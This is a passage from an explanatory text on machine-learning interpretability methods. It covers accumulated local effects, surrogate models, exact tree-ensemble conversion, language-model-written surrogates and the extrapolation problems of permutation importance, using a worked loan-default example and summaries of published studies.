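2. **Differences.** For each case, replace the feature's value with the upper edge of its bin and then with the lower edge, and subtract the second prediction from the first. The other features keep their values.
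3. **Averages.** Average these differences within each bin.
4. **Sums.** Add up the averages from the lowest bin to the highest.
5. **Centring.** Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the cases.

| Applicant (x₁, x₂) | Bin | Prediction at lower edge | Prediction at upper edge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 to 2 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 to 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| (3, 4) | 2 to 4 | 29 | 41 | 12 |
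| (4, 3) | 2 to 4 | 24 | 34 | 10 |

The averages are 5 and 11, so the curve passes through 0, 5 and 16. For centring, each applicant counts with the curve's value at the upper edge of her bin, which gives a mean of 10.5. The final values are −10.5, −5.5 and 5.5. In general, before centring,

ALE(x) = Σ_{k ≤ k(x)} (1/n_k) Σ_{i in bin k} [f(z_k, x_Cᵢ) − f(z_{k−1}, x_Cᵢ)]

where z_{k−1} and z_k are the edges of bin k, n_k is the number of cases in it, and k(x) is the bin that contains x. Each subtraction compares a person with herself, so her missed bills cannot pass for an effect of the overdraft. And since the feature moves only within its bin, the model mostly sees plausible inputs.

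Both curves rise by 16 points in total, but the ALE curve is steeper on the right (5.5 points per month, against 2.5 on the left) because the effect of a month in overdraft grows with missed bills, and people on the right of the plot have more of them. If the model had no x₁x₂ term, ALE and partial dependence would agree exactly, both rising by 2 points per month, while the conditional average would still rise by 5.

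Statisticians disagree about which curve is better when features interact and are correlated. For f = x₁x₂, where the features are standard normal with correlation ρ, the partial dependence curve is zero everywhere and the ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. Apley considers the choice largely academic because, with an interaction this strong, nobody should interpret either curve without also plotting the two features together. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) cites Grömping's argument that partial dependence is the sounder concept. If a model is the product of a function of x_S and a function of the other features, partial dependence recovers the first function up to a constant factor, even when the features are correlated. ALE guarantees this only when x_S is independent of the other features.

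An ALE curve is also harder to apply to a single person, because it joins small changes measured on different people. In the example, the step from 0 to 2 months comes from two applicants and the step from 2 to 4 from two others. The curve changes by 16 points between 0 and 4 months, but the first applicant's prediction would change by 12 points if she went from 0 months to 4.

### Bins and sample size

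ALE needs two predictions per case, however many bins there are, while partial dependence needs one per case for every grid value. With 50 grid values per feature, partial dependence takes 25 times as many predictions for one feature and 625 times as many for a plot of two features. On census data for 30,162 people, Apley computed an ALE curve with 500 bins in about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve with 100 grid values in about 9 minutes. The two kinds of plot were nearly identical on those data.

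The analyst must choose the bins. Narrow bins keep the altered inputs close to real ones but leave few cases to average. If the lender divides 1,000 applicants into 100 bins, each step of the curve averages over about ten people, and the curve's final value also includes the errors from the 99 earlier steps. Wide bins give steadier averages but move people further from their actual values. With a single bin from 0 to 4 months, the curve in the example is a straight line that rises 16 points, the same as partial dependence. A yes/no feature has only one step, from 0 to 1, and averaging that step over all applicants also gives the partial dependence result. In the original loan example, ALE therefore rises by 0.16 for A and 0.12 for B.

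Plots of two features need much more data than plots of one. Apley plotted age against weekly working hours on a grid of 50 × 50 cells, which leaves about 12 people per cell on average. Because age and hours are unevenly distributed, some cells held nobody, and he marked them in black. The plot is also easy to misread because it shows only the interaction, not the separate effects of age and hours. For 75-year-olds, going from 35 to 80 hours lowered the interaction value by 0.5, which could suggest that longer hours reduced their predicted chance of a high income. Once he added the separate effect of hours, the prediction rose by about 0.6 on the log-odds scale.

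### Importance from the variance of a curve

A feature is important to the model's predictions if its curve varies a lot across the values that people actually have. The variance of the curve, Var[f_S(X_S)], measures this. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) trace versions of this score based on partial dependence to Friedman and Popescu and to Greenwell and colleagues, and define the same score for ALE curves. At launch the score is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.16² = 0.0041 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.12² = 0.0013 for B. A's score is more than three times B's, while its permutation importance is 1.4 times B's.

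The two measures differ because a single curve averages away the interaction. In the loan example, the curve's variance is half of the average-effect term in Fisher and colleagues' formula for permutation importance. The variance leaves out the formula's other term, which is 0.0104 for both features because they share one interaction.

Zhu and Apley add a score that includes interactions. They keep the differences within each bin separate, rather than averaging them, and join them end to end, one from each bin, to form a collection of curves. The total-effect score is the variance over both the feature's values and the curves. It equals the ordinary ALE score if the feature does not interact with any other, and is larger otherwise. Applying the idea to the loan model means drawing a straight line between each applicant's two predictions and shifting all the lines to zero at the feature's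 mean. The total scores are 0.00928 for A and 0.00648 for B, half the permutation scores. B's total is five times its single-curve score, which suggests that variable income affects the predictions mostly through the interaction.

The result depends on how the analyst joins the differences. The simplest way is by rank, so that the smallest difference in each bin goes into the same curve. If the model's predictions are jagged, as a random forest's often are, this collects the downward errors in one curve and the upward errors in another, which inflates the score. In a test of a random forest with a feature unrelated to the outcome, the square root of the score was 0.213 with rank joining. A second version, which joins cases that are similar in the remaining features, reduced it to 0.041.

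In a neural network that predicted hourly bike rentals, the working-day feature ranked fifth of ten by the ordinary ALE score but second by the total score. A plot of working day against hour showed that the rankings differed because the morning and evening peaks appeared only on working days.

Zhu and Apley also tested the scores on two strongly correlated features of nearly equal importance. They trained 100 neural networks, each on a fresh sample of 200 cases. In the worst run for Shapley values, the two features scored 0.689 and 0.005. In the worst run for ALE, they scored 0.202 and 0.379. Zhu and Apley took the variance of each feature's own term in the true formula as the correct score. This standard suits an analyst who wants to know how the model uses each feature, rather than what information that feature adds to the others.

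### Reading a plot causally

A partial dependence plot always describes an intervention on the model's input. *Causality Learning* (2020) presents these plots and ICE curves as ways to measure how predictions change after such an intervention. For the real outcome to change in the same way, the remaining features X_C must form a valid adjustment set. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, citing Zhao and Hastie, requires them to satisfy the back-door criterion, a standard test for such a set. They must not include anything that the plotted feature itself influences, and they must block every path that links the feature to the outcome through a cause of the feature. If they do, the average outcome after setting the feature to x_S is

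E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[ E(Y | x_S, X_C) ]

where "do" stands for an intervention in the world and the outer expectation runs over the marginal distribution of X_C. The right-hand side is the partial dependence function, with the true average outcome in place of the model's prediction. The model therefore also has to predict well at every combination of values that enters the average, which is a stronger requirement than good accuracy on test data. An ALE curve does not follow this formula. If features interact and correlate, it can differ from the average causal effect even when the model is perfect.

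The criterion may hold for one feature and fail for another. Suppose the loan model gives the true risk an applicant would have if the lender could set their features, but a variable income also pushes people into overdraft, raising the probability of A = 1 from 0.2 to 0.5. The plot for A is still valid because averaging over B accounts for a common cause of overdraft use and default. The criterion fails for B, whose plot keeps everyone's overdraft use as it was. With 10% of applicants on a variable income, 23% of all applicants use an overdraft, so the plot for B rises by 0.6 × 0.23 = 0.138. The full effect of moving everyone from a steady to a variable income is larger, raising average risk by 0.33, from 0.12 to 0.45. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) calls these two quantities direct and total dependence and draws a separate curve for each. To draw the total curve, the analyst has to supply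 a causal model of how the features influence one another.

Unmeasured causes are another problem, which Zhu and Apley illustrate with Pearl and Mackenzie's example of sailors and scurvy. A regression of scurvy on citrus consumption might suggest that citrus juice prevents the disease, but boiled juice did not help, because boiling degrades the vitamin C that prevents scurvy. No plot of citrus consumption could have revealed this if the data contained nothing about vitamin C. According to *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020), observational data alone can neither confirm nor refute the back-door criterion, nor can they validate the causal model needed to check it. One option is to estimate upper and lower bounds on the effect instead of a single curve.

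## Surrogate models

Importance scores and dependence plots describe one or two features at a time. A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the complex model as a whole, so a reader can follow any case from its features to a prediction. Analysts use small decision trees, lists of if-then rules and linear formulas as surrogates.

### TREPAN and the general procedure

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree from a trained neural network. TREPAN needs only the network's predictions, so it can also work with other kinds of model. Many earlier methods required a particular type of network or training procedure.

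When an ordinary algorithm grows a tree, each split divides the training data, and the lowest splits rest on very few cases. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases and labelling them with the network. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. It draws the value of each feature separately from that feature's marginal distribution, while keeping to the conditions that lead to the current branch. The next branch to grow is the one with the highest value of

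reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of cases that arrive at branch n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those cases on which the tree and the network agree. A split can also combine several conditions, for example by requiring at least two out of three.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems, with at most 15 splits per tree. The trees' predictions matched their networks' on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. The trees also predicted the real outcomes better than trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, had learned directly from the data, though the difference was not statistically significant on one problem. For heart disease, the network classified 84.5% of cases correctly, the TREPAN tree 81.8% and the C4.5 tree 71.0%.

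Most surrogate methods follow the same steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, either real cases or generated ones.
2. Run the complex model f on them and record its predictions.
3. Fit a simple model g to those predictions, with some limit on its size.
4. Measure how closely g matches f on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) writes the third step as minimizing L(g, f) + λR(g), where L measures the disagreement between the surrogate g and the original model f, R measures the surrogate's complexity, and λ sets how much disagreement the analyst will accept for a simpler surrogate. The LIME method fits a linear surrogate around a single case, so its explanation is local rather than global.

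### The loan model's surrogate at launch

Suppose the lender wants a tree with only one split. The best choice is A (overdraft use). The tree then predicts the model's average in each group: 0.10 for the 800 applicants without an overdraft and 0.26 for the 200 with one. The first number is exact for everyone in the group. In the second group, the model predicts 0.2 for 180 people and 0.8 for 20, so the mean squared error over all applicants is

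(180 × 0.06² + 20 × 0.54²) / 1,000 = 0.00648

To judge whether this is large, the lender can compare it with the variance of the model's predictions, which is 0.010576. The share of variance that the surrogate explains is

R² = 1 − E[(g(X) − f(X))²] / Var[f(X)] = 1 − 0.00648 / 0.010576 = 0.39

So the best one-split tree explains 39% of the variance. Other simple surrogates do better or worse on the same applicants:

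| Surrogate | Its predictions | Mean squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.132 | 0.01058 | 0% |
| Split on B | 0.12 or 0.24 | 0.00928 | 12% |
| Split on A | 0.10 or 0.26 | 0.00648 | 39% |
| Linear formula | 0.088 + 0.16A + 0.12B | 0.00518 | 51% |
| One split on "both A and B" | 0.118 or 0.80 | 0.00147 | 86% |
| Split on B, then on A if B = 1 | 0.12, 0.10 or 0.80 | 0.00144 | 86% |
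| Split on A, then on B if A = 1 | 0.10, 0.20 or 0.80 | 0 | 100% |

The linear formula has the same slopes as the partial dependence plots and, like them, misses the interaction. A combined condition, like those in TREPAN, captures most of the interaction in a single split.

For models that output a class, analysts often report the share of cases on which the surrogate and the model agree. If one class is rare, this share can be high even when the surrogate never predicts that class. Suppose the lender rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 0.5. The model rejects 20 applicants and the tree that splits on A rejects nobody, yet they agree on 98% of applicants, the same score as a surrogate that uses no features and approves everyone.

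### Choosing the inputs

A surrogate that is much simpler than the model will usually be wrong somewhere, and the analyst's choice of inputs determines where. If she fits the one-split tree only to applicants with an overdraft, it splits on income, predicts 0.2 or 0.8, and matches the model exactly for them. But it predicts 0.8 for an applicant with a variable income and no overdraft, while the model predicts 0.1.

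She could also ignore the applicants and query the model once for each of the four combinations of A and B. The best tree again splits on A but now predicts 0.1 and 0.5, because half of the queries with an overdraft also have a variable income. It explains 47% of the variance in the model's four outputs. On the real applicants, its mean squared error is 0.018, which is higher than the error from predicting 0.132 for everyone.

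Early work on replacing many trees with one "born-again" tree defined the task as finding the tree that best represents the model for a given probability distribution of inputs. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) quotes this definition. A reported fidelity therefore means little without a description of the inputs used to measure it, and the fidelity at launch may not hold for later applicants.

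*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a method that generates inputs more like the training data than TREPAN's. It first fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training inputs. Because each component can sit in a different region, the mixture can reproduce some of the dependence between features, which TREPAN loses by drawing each feature separately. At each branch, the method samples new inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading there, labels them with the black-box model and picks the split that best separates the labels. The older born-again method samples from the whole distribution and discards inputs that don't reach the branch, so it has few left deep in the tree.

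Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those from CART, a standard tree algorithm that doesn't generate new inputs. Their trees had higher fidelity in all 12 comparisons, though the difference was often small. For a random forest that predicted prostate cancer, their tree scored 0.900 and CART's scored 0.818. For one that predicted breast cancer, the scores were 0.957 and 0.945. These are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are calculated without the cases that both models label negative.

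They also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree the same procedure would build from unlimited samples. That tree may still differ from the model. For example, the loan tree with one split explains 39% of the variance however many applicants the lender samples.

### Fidelity, accuracy and mechanism

A surrogate can match a model closely and still predict real outcomes badly. The bad loan model from the discussion of permutation importance ignores income, and a tree with one split reproduces it with 100% fidelity. That tree predicts defaults much worse than a constant would. The launch tree has a fidelity of only 39%, yet it predicts defaults slightly better than a constant.

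A surrogate may be right where the model is wrong, which makes it a better predictor but a less faithful explanation of the model. On one of Craven and Shavlik's problems, recognizing stretches of DNA called promoters, the tree agreed with the network on 85.7% of test cases. The tree classified 87.6% correctly and the network 90.6%. Since there are only two classes, the tree must have been right and the network wrong in about 6% of cases.

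Bastani and colleagues used a surrogate decision tree to find a problem in a random forest that predicted the risk of diabetes. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree assigned a low risk to those who had any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes, and suggested that the patients had recently seen a doctor, who may also have advised them on lowering their risk. Bastani and colleagues confirmed the pattern in both the forest and the data. A standard importance score ranked none of these diagnoses among the forest's 40 most important features, because the pattern held only in this subgroup. The surrogate was useful because it was faithful to a questionable model. A hospital that trusted the forest's predictions might have withheld preventive care from people who needed it.

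A surrogate can also have high fidelity while using different features from the model. Suppose again that the lender's database stores overdraft use in two identical columns, and the model uses only the second. A surrogate tree that splits on the first column makes the same predictions as the model for every real applicant. But if an applicant persuades the lender to correct only the first column, the model's decision won't change.

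### Different surrogates with equal fidelity

Two surrogates in the table each explain 86% of the variance but would lead a reader to different conclusions. The first has one split and suggests that only the combination of an overdraft and a variable income matters. The second splits on income first, and predicts a risk of 0.12 for applicants with a steady income and 0.10 for those with a variable income and no overdraft. The 0.12 is higher only because it averages over steady earners with and without an overdraft. In the model, income makes no difference to people without an overdraft, but a reader of the second surrogate could wrongly conclude that a variable income makes them slightly safer. Neither surrogate shows that an overdraft adds 0.1 to the risk of steady earners.

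Surrogates that reproduce a model exactly can still differ in structure. The three-leaf tree that splits on overdraft use first reproduces the loan model perfectly, and so does a four-leaf tree that splits on income first and then on overdraft use in both branches. Someone who takes the first split as the most important factor would name overdraft use for the first tree and income for the second.

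Random sampling can also produce different trees. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and compared every pair, counting how many corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 samples per node, 52% matched, and with 20,000, 67% matched. For the older born-again method, the figures were 22% and 25%.

One remedy is to check each conclusion against the model before relying on it. Bastani and colleagues wrote questions for a user study, such as whether quitting smoking would lower the predicted risk of a certain group. They later used the forest itself to answer four of them. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and a rule list extracted from the same forest matched on three.

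### Surrogates written by a language model

A surrogate with enough terms can be very faithful but too long to read. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether a language model could write surrogates using only queries. They trained four kinds of model on the records of a large stroke trial to predict each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They made three copies of each of the eight models and planted one flaw in every copy, such as a reversed effect of age, for a total of 32 models.

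OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined each model three times. It had no access to the model's parameters or any patient records, and could only run code that sent inputs to the model and returned predictions. Its surrogates were sums of linear terms, products of two features, and "hinge" terms of the form β max(x − k, 0), which are zero unless x exceeds a threshold k. An analyst's surrogate, used for comparison, had smooth curves for the continuous features, linear terms for the others and two interactions. Liu and Yang measured fidelity on the inputs of patients who joined the trial later, comparing log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rather than probabilities.

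The language model's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, against 0.959 for the analyst's, and were more faithful for 28 of the 32 models. But they had a median of 128 terms, against 42 for the analyst's. The study doesn't show how the language model's surrogates would have performed with 42 terms, so the extra terms may account for much of the advantage.

Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, with a mean R² of 0.941 for the language model and 0.925 for the analyst. The language model's average error on them was 0.269 in log-odds, enough to move a prediction of 50% to about 57%. Access to the parameters of two networks raised the mean R² only from 0.947 to 0.951.

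The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script by Liu and Yang found all 24, though they had designed it for these three types of flaw and given it a list of known risk factors. The language model also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight models without planted flaws. Only 11% of them held in the later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. The surrogates described the models accurately, but many of the patterns those models had learned were noise.

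Liu and Yang studied only one language model and one data set, which is public and may have been in the language model's training data. This matters more for the proposed relationships than for the fidelity scores, which depend on each model's actual predictions.

### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers who cannot inspect a closed language model sometimes study an open one instead and assume that the findings apply to the closed one. The open model is then a surrogate, although it was not fitted to the closed model's predictions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

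The main test used 3,270 yes/no questions, each about a short passage. For every pair of models, it measured the squared correlation between the log-odds of their answers. It also measured how much each model's log-odds changed when sentences of the prompt were deleted one at a time. This change is the sentence's attribution, and the squared correlation between two models' attributions shows whether the models depend on the same parts of the text.

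The median agreement was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution agreement fell to 0.168. Across several sets of questions, predictions agreed more than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons. Random variation in the measurements doesn't explain the gap, since repeated sampling showed that attribution agreement could have reached at least 0.913.

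The gap partly reflects how agreement was measured. If two models answer most questions correctly, their log-odds form one cluster for "yes" questions and another for "no" questions, and this alone produces a high correlation. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the medians were much closer, at 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among "yes" questions that both models answered correctly, the median for predictions fell to 0.214, while the median for attributions rose to 0.559. The overall prediction score therefore mainly measures whether the models reach the same answers, rather than whether they are equally confident or use the same evidence.

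A surrogate can still work for some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time in the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported its own answer, and 47% of the time in the rest. The study could not include the Claude and GPT-5 families because their providers don't release the probabilities required for these measurements.

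### Exact conversion of tree ensembles

A single decision tree with enough splits can exactly reproduce a random forest, or any other ensemble of trees, on every possible input. The trees in an ensemble split each feature at a finite number of thresholds. These thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the ensemble's prediction is the same throughout each box.

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, give an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree. For a region R, let D(R) be the smallest depth that a tree needs to match the ensemble there. If the ensemble predicts the same class throughout R, then D(R) = 0. Otherwise,

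D(R) = 1 + min over splits of max[D(R_left), D(R_right)]

The algorithm works through ever smaller regions and stores each result to avoid recomputing it. The final tree always predicts the same class as the ensemble, but it does not reproduce the share of votes behind that class. Its fidelity doesn't depend on reference data, so its predicted class will match the ensemble's for any future applicant as long as the ensemble stays the same.

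The main obstacle is the number of boxes, which reaches 10¹⁰ with ten features and nine thresholds for each. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and in their tests the running time grew exponentially with the number of features. Even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble is NP-hard. A faster version of the algorithm is still guaranteed to match the ensemble exactly, but its trees have about 20% more leaves. It could handle a data set with 50 features in less than a minute.

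Exact trees can also be too large to read. Vidal and colleagues converted forests of ten shallow trees on six data sets. The forests had 51 leaves on average, and the exact trees of minimum depth had 567. When the algorithm minimized the number of leaves instead, the average was still 227. The increase varied widely between data sets, with 47 leaves becoming 71 for credit data and 61 becoming 2,279 for breast cancer data.

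Many of the extra splits separate inputs that never occur, such as male patients who are pregnant. Vidal and colleagues therefore removed every split that had no training cases on one side. This reduced the average number of leaves to 33 and lowered test accuracy only from 0.804 to 0.803. But the pruned trees are no longer guaranteed to match the forest where there were no training cases.

Vidal and Ferry describe other ways to simplify an ensemble without changing its predictions. Emine and colleagues keep some of the original trees and give them new weights. Their algorithm searches for an input on which the smaller ensemble and the original disagree, adjusts the weights so that they agree on it, and repeats until no such input exists. Later versions require agreement only for plausible inputs, so they can remove more trees. The analyst must then define which inputs are plausible, so the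 guarantee again depends on the choice of data.

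## Correlated features and inputs that never occur

Permutation importance shuffles a column to break the link between that feature and the outcome, but shuffling also breaks the feature's links to all the others. This does no harm in the original loan table, because overdraft use and variable income are independent and all four combinations occur among real applicants. When features depend on each other, the shuffled table can contain impossible cases. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Similarly, shuffling only the density feature described in *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* produces telescope images whose density contradicts their size, width and length.

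Partial dependence plots have the same problem because they set a feature to one value for everybody. So do interventional Shapley values, which ignore the dependence between features. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) notes that measuring the importance of pregnancy in a model that also includes gender means evaluating pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

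A model returns a prediction for an input describing a pregnant man, even though no training case resembles it. Training reduces errors only on the training cases, so this prediction is an extrapolation that depends on how the learning algorithm happens to fill in regions without data.

### Three models that agree on all the data

Suppose a bank charges a fee to every customer who uses an overdraft. For this example only, A = 1 means that an applicant uses an overdraft and B = 1 means that she paid an overdraft fee. The two features are always equal. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 have both and default with probability 0.8, while 800 have neither and default with probability 0.1. Three models fit these data equally well:

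- f₁ = 0.1 + 0.7A
- f₂ = 0.1 + 0.7B
- f₃ = 0.1 + 0.35A + 0.35B

Each model predicts 0.8 for the first group and 0.1 for the second, with the same squared error of 0.104. No test on applicants from this population could distinguish them.

As in the original loan example, shuffling A changes its value for 32% of applicants. The shuffled table then has 160 people with an overdraft and no fee, and 160 with a fee and no overdraft, although no such people exist. The other 680 rows are unchanged and add nothing to the score, so A's importance comes entirely from impossible cases. For f₁, the prediction moves by 0.7 in each of these cases, so A's importance is 0.32 × 0.7² = 0.1568.

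| Model | Importance of A | Importance of B | Partial dependence rise for A | Partial dependence rise for B | Prediction for A = 1, B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.1568 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.80 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0.1568 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| f₃ | 0.0392 | 0.0392 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

These are only three of infinitely many possibilities. Write p for a model's prediction at A = 1, B = 0 and q for its prediction at A = 0, B = 1. For any model that matches the data,

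Importance of A = 0.16 × [(0.8 − q)² + (p − 0.1)²]

Importance of B = 0.16 × [(0.8 − p)² + (q − 0.1)²]

The values of p and q determine both scores, but the training data contain no information about either. ALE does not help, because for a yes/no feature it gives the same result as partial dependence.

Suppose the bank stops charging the fee to some customers, and one of them applies for a loan. She has A = 1 and B = 0. The three models predict 0.8, 0.1 and 0.45, so a lender that rejects anyone above 0.5 would refuse her with f₁ and accept her with f₂ or f₃. The right decision depends on whether the overdraft or the fee signals trouble repaying, and the launch data could not show which. The models' predictions for this input already differed at launch, but nobody had a reason to notice until she applied.

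The permutation scores were a useful warning because they showed that f₁ ignores the fee and f₂ ignores the overdraft, which the models' accuracy could not reveal. Conditional permutation would have hidden this difference. Everyone with the same value of B also has the same value of A, so shuffling within those groups changes nothing and both features score zero in all three models. A lender would be wrong to conclude from those zeros that neither feature matters, since shuffling A and B together gives a score of 0.1568 for every model.

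### How forests and neural networks extrapolate

Hooker and colleagues separate two problems. Shuffling assumes that each feature could change on its own, which may be unrealistic, and this is a problem even if the model is known exactly. The second problem is that a trained model only estimates the true relationship, and may do so poorly where there are no data. They argue that the second problem is at least as important as the first.

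Hooker and colleagues studied this by simulating an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features, x₁ to x₅, have a weight of 1, and the others have weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features are independent except x₁ and x₂, which can be correlated. A linear regression gives sensible permutation scores here, because the expected score is 2β²Var(X) however strongly the features correlate. (For f₁, this is 2 × 0.49 × 0.16 = 0.1568.) In flexible models, however, they found that permutation importance overstated the importance of x₁ and x₂, and that the error grew with the correlation. An analyst who repeatedly drops the lowest-ranked feature could therefore keep two nearly identical features and discard a stronger predictor.

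*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* uses a simpler simulation to show how this happens in a random forest. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has no effect but correlates strongly with x₁. The training cases therefore lie close to a diagonal line, and the corners on either side of it are empty. Each tree divides the space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each one, so a rectangle that covers part of an empty corner must extend to the diagonal to include any cases. In the corner where x₁ is low and x₂ is high, some rectangles extend to cases with a similar x₁ and give predictions that are about right, while others extend to cases with a similar x₂, where x₁ is also high, and give predictions that are too high. The forest averages the two, so its predictions in the corner depend partly on x₂. Shuffling x₂ moves many cases into the corners,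 which makes x₂ look important.

Neural networks have a different weakness. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on data of this kind and found that the networks' predictions differed much more away from the diagonal. A single network's curve can rise or fall steeply there by chance, which inflates the feature's importance when its values are shuffled. More data may reduce the problem. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test with 2,000 training cases, permutation importance for x₁ and x₂ rose in the forest, but in the neural network it stayed close to its value for independent features.

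Hooker and colleagues recommend either drawing new values of a feature conditionally on the others or training a new model after disrupting the feature. They call doing both "essentially the gold standard". The first option requires at least one extra model to predict the feature from the others, and the second requires at least one extra model of the outcome.

The choice of method can change which features look important. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high with ordinary shuffling but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Someone selecting features by the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which mattered more in the second ranking.

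### Restricted permutations

Borgonovo and colleagues argue that analysts should stop using unrestricted shuffles. One of them, Cynthia Rudin, helped develop an earlier form of conditional permutation, which shuffles only the errors in predicting the feature from the other features. They show that this method can still create cases outside the range of the data. For example, if a feature runs from 0 to 1 and its predicted value for one case is 0.95, adding another case's error of 0.1 gives 1.05.

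Their main proposal fixes this by working with ranks:

1. Replace each feature's values with the values of a standard bell curve at the same ranks, so that the median becomes 0 and the 84th percentile becomes about 1.
2. Predict the transformed feature from the other transformed features.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the feature's original scale by rank.

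The last step can return only values within the observed range. If the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning they are jointly normal after the first step, Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones. Many real tables don't meet this condition. A Gaussian copula cannot represent a strict rule such as "nobody finishes school before birth", because it gives every combination of two features' values some probability unless the features are perfectly correlated. The method would make cases that break the rule rarer without ruling them out.

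A second version uses knockoffs, artificial features built to depend on one another as the real ones do. A third derives two importance scores from the small steps of ALE, but one of them was still far from the correct values in the ten-feature test.

The effect of extrapolation was largest in a test on Boston house prices. The model, a linear regression with products of pairs of features, was the most accurate of the three tested and explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. With unrestricted shuffling, the share of land zoned for large plots had an importance of about 220. The variance of the house prices was 84, so the model's predictions on the shuffled data were much worse than predicting the average price for every house. With the rank-based method, the importance of this feature fell to 0.72, and that of the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65. The property tax rate and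 access to highways were then the most important features.

Shapley values for the same regression were just as strange. For a house with a price of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars) and a predicted price of 6.0, the Shapley value of the tax rate was 448. The software calculated this value by running the model on invented combinations of features, and some of the resulting predictions were around −1,000. A random forest on the same data was much less affected, which makes sense because its predictions are averages of real prices and so stay within their range.

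Borgonovo and colleagues also suggest plotting the distribution of the model's predictions before and after shuffling as a simple check. In the regression, unrestricted shuffling produced a long tail of predictions that did not appear for real houses. The check would miss the problem in f₁, f₂ and f₃, because even their predictions for impossible applicants are plausible probabilities.

Restricting the shuffle does not give a single correct score either. The knockoff version gave the zoning feature an importance of 54, which is 75 times the rank-based score. Both methods are meant to keep the new cases realistic, but they evidently produced different ones, and the regression was very sensitive to the difference.

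Restricted scores also have a different meaning, because they measure what a feature adds to the information in the other features. In the ten-feature simulation, the correct conditional importance of x₁ is 0.167 when all features are independent and 0.033 when its correlation with x₂ is 0.9. At that correlation, x₁ ranks below x₇, which scores 0.044 with half the weight of x₁. A low score may therefore mean that a feature has little effect, or that another feature carries nearly the same information. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing or shuffling pairs of features together to distinguish the two cases.

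### A simulation with mild correlations

Features are rarely perfectly equal. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested whether ordinary correlations do much damage. They generated data sets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was always a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in some data sets and correlated in others, but mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20.

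They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, then ranked the features with permutation importance, partial dependence, SHAP and LIME. They compared each ranking with the ranking of the weights that generated the data, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

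With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three features with the largest weights dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight moved up. An analyst with only one data set could not tell whether her ranking was one of the bad ones.

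Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods often fail to show what drives a model's behaviour. Their test does not quite measure this, because it compares the rankings with the weights behind the data, not with anything in the fitted models. Suppose that in the overdraft example only the overdraft affects default, but training produces f₂. Permutation importance would correctly show that f₂ uses only the fee, but the ranking would be scored as exactly backwards. A low score can therefore mean either that the explanation misdescribed the model, or that it accurately described a model that had learned something other than the true weights. Comparing the rankings from the linear regression with its fitted coefficients would help to distinguish these two cases.

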